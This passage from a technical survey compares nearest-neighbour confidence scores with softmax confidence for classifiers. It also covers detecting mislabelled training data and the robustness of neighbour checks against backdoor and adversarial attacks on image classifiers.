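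Naushad and Voiculescu, in *Super-TrustScore*, extend the method with two ratios. The local ratio replaces each single nearest example with the average distance to k examples, which reduces the influence of outliers. The global ratio uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class's mean while allowing for the class's spread in each direction:

local = mean distance to k nearest examples of other classes / mean distance to k nearest examples of the predicted class

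global = smallest Mahalanobis distance to another class / Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class

They put both ratios on a common scale using held-out data and add them. Their test used a classifier trained on skin-lesion images from the HAM10k collection, with two further collections from other places and cameras. The table gives AURC, so lower is better:

| Test images | Accuracy | Softmax | Trust score | Local | Global | Super-TrustScore |
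|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10k | 77% | 0.073 | 0.061 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Hospital in Barcelona | 52% | 0.384 | 0.358 | 0.352 | 0.285 | 0.283 |
| Smartphones in Brazil | 39% | 0.521 | 0.486 | 0.475 | 0.489 | 0.454 |

Super-TrustScore's AURC was 31%, 26% and 13% lower than that of softmax confidence on the three collections. The paper gives larger percentages because it divides each difference by the average of the two values. Super-TrustScore also beat an ensemble of four networks on all three collections. Its better ranking could not make the classifier usable on the smartphone images, where 48% of the predictions in the top-ranked half were wrong, compared with 53% for softmax confidence.

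### Neighbours at every layer

An input can have dogs as neighbours in the early layers and cats in the last one. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for such disagreements by searching for K neighbours at every layer. For each possible label j, they count the neighbours that have a different label:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of the number of neighbours whose label is not j

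This count is called nonconformity. For each label j, a method called conformal prediction computes the share of held-out calibration examples whose nonconformity with their true labels is at least as high as the input's nonconformity with j. The method predicts the label with the largest share, and that share is the prediction's credibility.

For example, four layers with K = 75 give 300 neighbours. If 60 of them are not cats, the nonconformity of "cat" is 60. If 90 of 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 60 or more, the result for "cat" is 90/750 = 0.12. If every other label has a lower result, the method predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.12.

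Credibility measures how unusual the neighbours' disagreement is compared with what is typical for ordinary inputs, not the chance that the prediction is right. Up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs can therefore have a credibility below 0.1, even if the classifier is right about nearly all of them.

Papernot and McDaniel found that credibility was lower on average than softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs. When they gave letters to a network trained on digits, credibility averaged 6% and softmax confidence averaged 33%. For CIFAR-10 images given to a network trained on house numbers, the averages were 15% and 52%. But credibility also varied widely on ordinary house numbers, while softmax confidence stayed mostly above 0.8. The lower averages therefore don't establish that credibility is better at separating unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones, and they provide no evidence about errors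 on ordinary inputs.

Computing a support score requires a stored reference set and a nearest-neighbour search for each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used an approximate search because the first layers in their experiments produced tens of thousands of numbers per input.

Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz (2025), in *A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers*, keep the layers separate instead of adding up their votes. They compute two measures:

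- Decision change records whether the neighbours' most common label differs from the one in the layer before. If the most common labels in five layers are dog, dog, cat, dog and cat, there are three changes.
- Layer uncertainty is the entropy of the neighbours' labels in each layer, −Σ p log p, where p is a class's share of the neighbours. It is 0 if they all agree.

A logistic regression turns each set of measures into a prediction of whether the network is right. These are the AUROCs:

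| Inputs to the regression | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.900 | 0.713 |
| Decision change | 0.837 | 0.711 |
| Layer uncertainty | 0.926 | 0.723 |
| All three | 0.929 | 0.738 |

The digit results are imprecise because the 2,000 test images contained only about 32 errors, which gives an AUROC near 0.92 a standard error of about 0.03. Softmax confidence alone did best on the digits by another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, with 0.340 compared with 0.279 for all three inputs together. This measure gives most weight to whether errors appear at the very top of the risk ranking. The CIFAR-10 gain was measured on hundreds of errors, but the network was only 61% accurate, so a more accurate one might benefit less.

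### Learning how to read the neighbourhood

Support uses a fixed formula, while the Neighborhood Uncertainty Classifier, or NUC, learns one. This is the error-predicting model from *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*. It has the form

u = g({zᵢ, 1[yᵢ = c]} for the K neighbours, softmax confidence)

where g is a small neural network that adds up its results over the neighbours, so their order makes no difference. The table gives AUROCs for ImageNet and two variants of it, with label agreement again meaning an unweighted vote of 200 neighbours:

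| Test images | Softmax confidence | Label agreement | NUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.844 | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| Newly collected photographs | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.862 |

Label agreement performed worse than softmax confidence in every comparison, but NUC, which combines neighbours with softmax confidence, performed better than both. Some of this gain may come from the neighbours' latent vectors rather than their labels, because NUC also receives those vectors and could learn from them that some regions of the latent space contain many errors.

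Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, developed NeighborAgg, a method separate from ProCal. It finds the K nearest examples in every class and converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). With C classes this gives a list h of C × K similarities. NeighborAgg combines them with the classifier's probabilities p:

t = softmax(Wᵀ σ([W_h h, W_p p]))

The matrices W, W_h and W_p contain weights learned from held-out data, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The score is the entry of t for the predicted class. Because the weights can differ between classes, the method can rely on neighbours for some classes and on the network's probabilities for others.

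NeighborAgg had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence in all 12 settings: three tabular datasets with three classifiers each, and three image datasets. The largest gain was from 0.853 to 0.991, for a logistic regression that recognised letters from tabular measurements. The smallest was from 0.913 to 0.915, on pictures of clothing. Logistic regression draws only straight boundaries between classes, so neighbours can correct many of its errors, but they are less useful for a deep network.

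W_h has C × C × K weights. With K = 10, that is 1,000 weights for ten classes but 10 million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is too many to fit reliably on a few thousand held-out images.

### How often neighbour scores beat softmax confidence

Naushad and Voiculescu cite a large 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues as finding that alternatives to softmax confidence often fail to beat it consistently. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes the 2023 evidence more strongly, saying that softmax confidence is still the best score across a wide range of datasets and networks.

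The experiments above allow a rough count. It includes only scores with fixed formulas on classifiers with ordinary training, and uses AURC for the skin lesions and AUROC elsewhere:

| Experiments | Neighbour score | Wins over softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelbaum and Weinshall, three image datasets | Distance-weighted vote | 1 of 3 |
| *Density estimation in representation space*, ImageNet and two variants | Label agreement | 0 of 3 |
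| Xiong and colleagues, tabular data | Trust score | 3 of 9 |
| Xiong and colleagues, image data | Trust score | 2 of 3, with one tie |
| Naushad and Voiculescu, skin lesions | Trust score | 3 of 3 |

Support scores won 9 comparisons, lost 11 and tied one. Many of these comparisons share data or a classifier, so the totals don't give a general success rate. The wins came mostly on small image or tabular datasets and on the skin lesions, where classes overlap heavily. None came on ImageNet. The table doesn't include NED itself, but the closest evidence is consistent with these results. In DuFP's benchmark, margin beat DATIS, which uses NED's formula, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

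No score can use information that the latent space lacks. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to detect tumours in two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One kind showed the tissue after ordinary staining, and the other recorded infrared light, which carries more chemical information. The infrared networks were less accurate (76% compared with 84%) and relied almost entirely on the overall spectrum instead of the tissue's structure. When they were retrained on images with all spatial detail removed, their accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

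Oh and colleagues rejected the most uncertain predictions according to each of 11 scores, including one based on nearest neighbours, and measured calibration on the rest. The infrared networks were worse calibrated under every score. The researchers suggest that subtle differences in tissue structure barely showed in the latent space. If so, a neighbour search would detect little of them. The experiment compares networks rather than scores, so it does not establish whether nearest neighbours work better than softmax confidence.

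### When a second score helps and when it hurts

A score that performs worse than softmax confidence on its own may still improve it when the two are combined, as label information did in NUC. Shin and Kim measured how much of the information in a neighbour score is already in softmax confidence. They compared distances to examples of the predicted class with distances to the whole training set. Using the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. They conclude that the two sources provide mostly the same information about how well the classes separate. Support measures that kind of information, so it probably also overlaps heavily with softmax confidence.

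Their own method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the latent vectors vary most and looks for neighbours in what remains. It measures the distance r from an input to the 100th nearest example of the predicted class, counting only examples that the network classified correctly. It then ranks softmax confidence and r against the values for correct held-out predictions and combines the two percentiles:

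score = w · ln(softmax percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(distance percentile)

A high percentile means a typical, trustworthy value. Held-out data determine the weight w. CANARY matched or improved the excess AURC of softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted data, which covered five networks. The gains were largest on natural changes, such as unusual photographs and artistic renditions, and smaller where softmax confidence already ranked predictions well. Two versions of the same network, with softmax confidence of different quality, gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC.

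A poor combination can do harm. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and measured the distance from each input to the average latent vector of its predicted class. This is simpler than a neighbour score. A logistic regression then combined the scores:

| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Errors among the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
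| Softmax confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | 461 |
| Softmax confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 282 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | 286 |

Adding distance to the score lowered the AUROC by 0.042, even though errors lay farther from their class average than correct predictions did. Most of the drop came from the most trusted predictions. Gogulapati suggests that their softmax confidences were all so close to 1 that small random differences in distance changed their order.

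If that explanation is right, using log odds should help. The confidences 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by only 0.0099, but their log odds are 4.6 and 9.2, so a regression on log odds can keep them well apart. Gogulapati used one dataset and one trained network and did not test this remedy.

### Testing support on one's own classifier

Published results vary too much to settle whether support will help a particular network. A team can find out with labelled examples:

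1. Set aside labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and divide them at random into a fitting half and a test half.
2. Choose K and τ on the fitting half.
3. On the test half, compute the AUROC of softmax confidence and of support, and the risk of each at the coverage the team plans to use.
4. On the fitting half, fit one logistic regression on softmax confidence alone and another on softmax confidence and support. Compare them on the test half.
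5. Calculate a 95% interval for each difference.
6. Repeat the comparison for each predicted class and on shifted data, without refitting anything.

The number of errors limits the precision of the AUROC more than the number of examples does. If the test half has 2,500 examples and the network is 95% accurate, it makes about 125 errors, and an AUROC of 0.90 then has a standard error of about 0.02.

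The regression with both scores is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a · log(q / (1 − q)) + b · log(s / (1 − s)) + d

where p is the estimated chance that the prediction is right, q is the softmax confidence and s is the support. Support keeps its earlier limits of 0.005 and 0.995. Softmax confidence needs wider ones, such as 0.000001 and 0.999999, because its values near 1 still carry information. Suppose a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and d = −0.5. A prediction with a softmax confidence of 0.98 then gets p = 0.98 if its support is 0.995, but 0.86 if its support is 0.2.

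A simple table can show the same effect. Suppose 1,000 predictions have softmax confidence between 0.95 and 0.99. If 15 of the 100 with the lowest support are wrong, but only 18 of the other 900, the error rates are 15% and 2%, so support helps identify errors that softmax confidence misses. If both groups had an error rate of about 3%, support would not help identify errors in that range.

Using support is justified if it raises AUROC or lowers risk on the test half. A positive b is not enough, because the weight on distance in Gogulapati's regression also had the expected sign, yet the ranking got worse. If the team needs probabilities, log loss is worth comparing too. The fair baseline for log loss is the regression on softmax confidence alone, because fitting it can also correct overconfidence.

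The interval for the difference between two AUROCs comes from 2,000 random samples of the test half, each drawn with replacement and the same size as the test half. Both AUROCs are computed on each sample, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Using the same sample for both scores removes much of the chance variation they share. By this method, Gogulapati's drop of 0.042 had an interval from 0.035 to 0.049, while the interval for the tiny gain from adding entropy to softmax confidence included zero. These intervals do not cover variation between training runs, and measuring that requires training the network again.

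The class-by-class comparison shows whether a gain in overall AUROC comes only from differences between classes. Suppose the network makes most of its errors when it predicts "cat", and cats generally have lower support than cars. Support could then raise the overall AUROC by giving all cat predictions low scores, without separating the right ones from the wrong ones. The predicted class alone would give the same information with less computation. Classes with only a few errors have to be grouped, since their separate AUROCs would be mostly noise.

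A team that must keep the error rate below a fixed limit needs a further labelled sample to set the threshold. Gogulapati used 1,000 images for this. Entropy accepted 846 of them with 15 errors, an observed error rate of 1.8%. After allowing for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size considered, the upper confidence limit was 4.0%, so the rule met a target of 5%. A weaker ranking matters more when labels are scarce. With only 250 images, entropy could still meet the target while accepting 71% of test images, but the combination that included distance could not meet it at all.

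Shifted data can change both how the scores rank and how much risk a given threshold carries. In Naushad and Voiculescu's experiment, the half of predictions with the highest softmax confidence had a risk of 4% on images from the original collection and 39% on those from Barcelona. Selecting half by Super-TrustScore instead lowered these figures to 2% and 28%, but a team that expected a 2% risk would still have accepted fourteen times as many errors as expected on the Barcelona images.

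## Wrong training labels and deliberate attacks

The support formula treats every label in the reference set as correct. If some labels are wrong, correct predictions can get low support and wrong ones high support.

Suppose the network correctly predicts "cat" for a photograph whose K nearest training examples all show cats, but someone has labelled the nearest one "dog". It lies at a squared distance of 0.1 and the others all lie at 0.6, so each of the others has exp(−0.5/τ) times its weight. With correct labels, the support for "cat" would be 1. With the one wrong label it is:

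| τ | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

A larger K adds correctly labelled neighbours that outvote the mislabelled one, but only if τ is large enough to give them noticeable weight. In practice, the extra neighbours lie farther away, so raising K helps less than it does in the table. A large τ also gives more weight to distant examples of other classes.

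Changing K or τ doesn't correct the average support score when wrong labels are common. If 15% of cat images are mislabelled at random, the support for "cat" among neighbours that all show cats averages 0.85 for any K and τ. A larger K only brings individual scores closer to that average. The scores may still rank predictions in the same order, and a calibration map fitted on correctly labelled held-out examples can correct the probabilities.

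Labelling errors do more harm when similar images share them. Suppose the annotators labelled a whole group of white dogs "cat". *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that networks tend to memorise wrong labels, so the network has probably learned to call a new white dog "cat". The new dog's neighbours are also labelled "cat", so this wrong prediction has support close to 1.

### Finding wrong labels with neighbours

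The same calculation can help find wrong labels. It scores each training example by how much its neighbours support its label, without counting the example as its own neighbour. If an example is labelled "dog" but its neighbours are all labelled "cat", somebody should check the label. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to Wilson, who in 1972 used a majority vote of the nearest neighbours to pick out doubtful examples.

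Disagreement with neighbouring labels does not prove that a label is wrong. In the Google Play study, the vote flagged about 27% of apps at every K tested, which could happen even if every label were right. Where 70% of similar apps belong to one class and 30% to the other, a majority vote flags nearly all of the 30%. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that neighbour agreement is also unreliable when classes differ greatly in size or consist of several clusters.

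Deleting every flagged example is therefore risky. In the region just described, it would raise the support for the larger class from about 0.7 to 1, although 30% of new inputs there would still belong to the other class. Deletion can also remove nearly all of a small class's examples. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for identifying radio transmitters from their signals, avoids this by keeping enough examples of every class. If people can check labels by hand, they should start with those with the lowest agreement and continue until the budget runs out.

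A network trained on wrong labels may place a mislabelled example in its latent space among examples of the class it was wrongly given, where its neighbours' labels support the error. *SEI-SHIELD* therefore looks for neighbours using features learned without labels. This prevents wrong labels from affecting which neighbours are found, but the features may separate the classes less well.

### A test with 10 neighbours

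In *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026) tested neighbour agreement on brain scans, bowel tissue, magnetic tiles and steel surfaces. The four training sets had between 1,069 and 5,712 images. The researchers changed 1% to 15% of the labels, either at random or by swapping the labels of similar images from different classes, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

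They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, without adapting it to the new images, to find each image's 10 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. They calculated agreement the same way as support, but for the label being checked, and weighted each neighbour by 1 / (dᵢ + ε), where dᵢ is its distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After rescaling agreement to run from 0 to 1, they subtracted it from 1 to get a suspicion score.

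With these weights, a near-duplicate can count for more than all the other neighbours combined. If one neighbour at a distance of 0.01 has the label "dog" and nine at 0.1 have the label "cat", the agreement for "cat" is 90/190, or 0.47. One wrong label can therefore make correct labels nearby look wrong, so it makes sense to check a flagged example's nearest neighbours as well.

The table compares three scores: neighbour agreement, how much a network's predictions vary when its weights vary at random, and a combination of the two. PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of flagged labels that are wrong as the threshold loosens.

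| Score | Random errors: AUROC | Random errors: PR | Look-alike errors: AUROC | Look-alike errors: PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour agreement | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Variation in predictions | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Neighbour agreement found random errors very well. On look-alike errors its AUROC was still high, but its PR was much lower and varied widely (0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.25). This gap between AUROC and PR can occur because correct labels greatly outnumber wrong ones. For example, if 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong, a threshold that flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones flags 400 wrong labels and 950 correct ones.

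Look-alike errors were harder to find than random errors and also did more damage, reducing the networks' accuracy by 6.2% on average, compared with 1.5% for random errors. However, the test may have been unusually hard for neighbour agreement, because the researchers chose which labels to swap using the same kind of ResNet-50 features that neighbour agreement uses. Real labelling mistakes may not follow those features so closely.

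When Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on the wrong labels, the neighbour score's performance fell by about 14% on average. This supports using a network that was not trained on the labels being checked.

Their combined score also revealed a labelling error in the brain-scan dataset, which an expert confirmed. The dataset contained the same image twice, once mirrored, and the two copies were labelled as different tumour types. Neighbour agreement can reveal such a contradiction but cannot show which label is right.

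Neighbours can also reveal wrong labels in a test set. Papernot and McDaniel developed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which searches for neighbours at every layer. They looked for test images where its prediction had high credibility but disagreed with the label. Among handwritten digits and house numbers, they found several images with wrong or ambiguous labels, including a 4 labelled as a 9, but they found none among traffic signs. Such labels are worth correcting before a test, because each one can make a correct prediction count as an error.

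### Deliberately corrupted training data

An attacker who can add images to the training data can use them for a backdoor attack, which teaches the network to predict a chosen class whenever an input contains a particular pattern. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes one that places the altered images close to clean images of the chosen class in the latent space. An input with the pattern could then have high support for that class and near neighbours.

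Replacing the reference set with trusted examples may not help, because the corrupted network would still place the input among genuine examples of the attacker's chosen class. Searching for neighbours in the latent space of a separate network trained on trusted data is more likely to show that the prediction disagrees with the neighbours' labels.

### Why a small change to an input can defeat the check

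An attacker may be able to alter only the input. An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change, often one people would not notice, that causes a wrong prediction. Ke (2025) points out in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* that such an attacker cannot alter stored reference vectors, because the system computes them in advance. But the attacker can change where the input's own latent vector falls among them.

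Whether the check can detect an attack depends on how far the attack moves the latent vector. Suppose cats lie at 0 on a line, dogs at 1 and the network's boundary at 0.5, with equal numbers of each among the neighbours and τ = 0.1. If an attack moves a cat to 0.52, the network predicts "dog" with a support of only 0.60. If it moves the cat to 0.70, the support for "dog" is 0.98. The neighbours' labels then strongly support the wrong prediction, and the input may not be isolated either.

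An attacker who doesn't account for the support score may stop just past the classifier's decision boundary, where some neighbours' labels still conflict with the prediction, while one who does will keep altering the input until the neighbours agree. If the score is computed on the penultimate layer, fooling the classifier and fooling the score are largely the same task, because the final layer and the neighbour search use the same latent vector. *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of attack detectors, notes that attackers who take a detector into account can often bypass it even if it looked reliable against other attacks. The study therefore tests its own detector with attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

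### NED's tests on attacked images

Karpusha and colleagues tested NED on altered images from CARS196, the collection of car photographs. They used three standard attacks: the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which takes one step, and the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which take many smaller ones. The strength is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. All figures are in per cent:

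| Attack | Strength | Accuracy: unweighted vote | Accuracy: NED | ECE: unweighted vote | ECE: NED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 10.4 | 1.9 |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| BIM | 0.1 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| BIM | 0.3 | 71.8 | 73.3 | 9.6 | 2.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| PGD | 0.3 | 76.1 | 78.0 | 10.9 | 2.9 |

NED stayed well calibrated under attack. On clean images, its accuracy was 91.5% and its ECE was 1.5%. Under the stronger BIM attack, accuracy fell to 73.3% but ECE rose only to 2.5%, so average confidence must have dropped by at least 14 points. Many of the altered images evidently had neighbours with mixed labels.

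The paper states that NED consistently outperformed the other methods, but in the table NED's accuracy under the weaker BIM attack is 80.4%, below the unweighted vote's 87.3%. The 80.4% may be a misprint, because in the other five tests NED was 0.1 to 0.4 points more accurate than the vote with Dudani's linear weights. That vote reached 88.4% under the weaker BIM attack, so a NED figure slightly above 88.4% would fit the pattern.

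None of these attacks was designed against the neighbours' vote. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked the latent space directly by moving each image away from examples of its own class. Their networks for CARS196 predicted the label of the single nearest neighbour and were 74.0% accurate on clean images. An attack of strength 0.01 reduced accuracy to 1.4% for one network and 0.7% for another. This strength is not directly comparable with those in the NED paper, because the networks differed and the pixel scales may have differed too. Even so, the results show that after small changes to the images, nearest neighbours in a metric-learning space can almost all have the wrong label. NED's low ECE in its own tests is not evidence that it would stay calibrated under such an attack.

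### Attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel presented Deep k-Nearest Neighbors partly as a defence against attacks. An altered image's neighbours in the network's early layers may still have the right labels, so the method can recover the right answer or give the wrong one low credibility.

Accuracy improved by very different amounts against attacks that ignored the neighbours. On handwritten digits, it rose from 27.1% for the network alone to 54.9% under FGSM, from 0.7% to 16.8% under BIM, and from 0.7% to 94.4% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong prediction, so it may leave the latent vector close to the boundary. Most of the remaining wrong predictions had low credibility.

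They also tried an attack that took the neighbours into account, altering an image so that its first-layer output resembled that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They argued that the successes were less serious than they looked, because the altered images were ambiguous or now showed the wrong digit.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed a stronger attack that took the neighbours at all layers into account. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of at most 0.2, it reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.83% to 17.44%, while the earlier attack reduced it only to 88.91%. With changes of up to 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. They found that these attacks usually spread the change over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning, although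 a few of the altered digits could pass for another digit. This weakens the earlier argument that successful attacks change what the image shows.

Rejecting predictions with credibility below 0.1 caught many of the altered images but let through 28% of them at the 0.2 limit and 43% at 0.3. It also lowered accuracy on clean images to 91.15%. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, and one that was might get more images past the threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a better guide to attacks than softmax confidence and thought the method had promise.

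They also observed that the altered images' neighbours generally still came from the right class in the first layer, but almost all came from the wrong one in the last layer. A support score uses only a late layer, so it would probably have been high for many of these images.

### Stronger tests and newer defences

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, also from 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner proposed a defence of their own, a neighbour vote in a network's latent space. They retested it the following year with an improved attack. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), the attack fooled every neighbour-based model on all 100 handwritten digits tested. The table gives the average size of the change needed, measured as Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixels, so higher is better:

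| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Neighbours in the penultimate layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbours at every layer | 1.75 | 2.46 |

With ordinary training, fooling a vote in the penultimate layer required a change to the image only 9% larger than fooling the network alone. Part of that difference may come from using a different attack on the network. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, doubled the change needed to fool the network alone, and no neighbour method matched it. But it lowered the network's accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 96.5%. Adding the penultimate-layer vote raised accuracy to 98.7% but removed some of the protection.

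In these tests the neighbours made the prediction. To get past a support check, an attack has to make the network predict a wrong class and also move the input close to training examples of that class, which may require a larger change. In an experiment with credibility, when at least about 98% of the neighbours across all layers had to come from the wrong class, the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39 and was clearly visible to people. Credibility may therefore still be useful as a filter, though Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack could overturn this result. Credibility also depends on the early layers, which an ordinary support score does not use.

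Panum and colleagues later tried to make the latent space itself harder to attack by adapting adversarial training to metric learning. On CARS196, this raised the share of attacked images whose nearest neighbour had the right label from about 1% to 36%, while the share for clean images fell only from 74% to 72%.

Ke trains several networks on different parts of the training data, and also on altered images, so that a single change to an image is less likely to fool them all. On three image collections, including CARS196, the method was much more robust than defences adapted from ordinary classifiers. But those experiments clustered unlabelled images, so they do not establish how well the method would protect a support score.

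A team that expects attacks should start with an adversarially trained network and test the support check with attacks that target the check itself. The team should run this test at the threshold it plans to use, and measure how many altered inputs with wrong predictions pass the check and how many correctly classified ordinary inputs it rejects.
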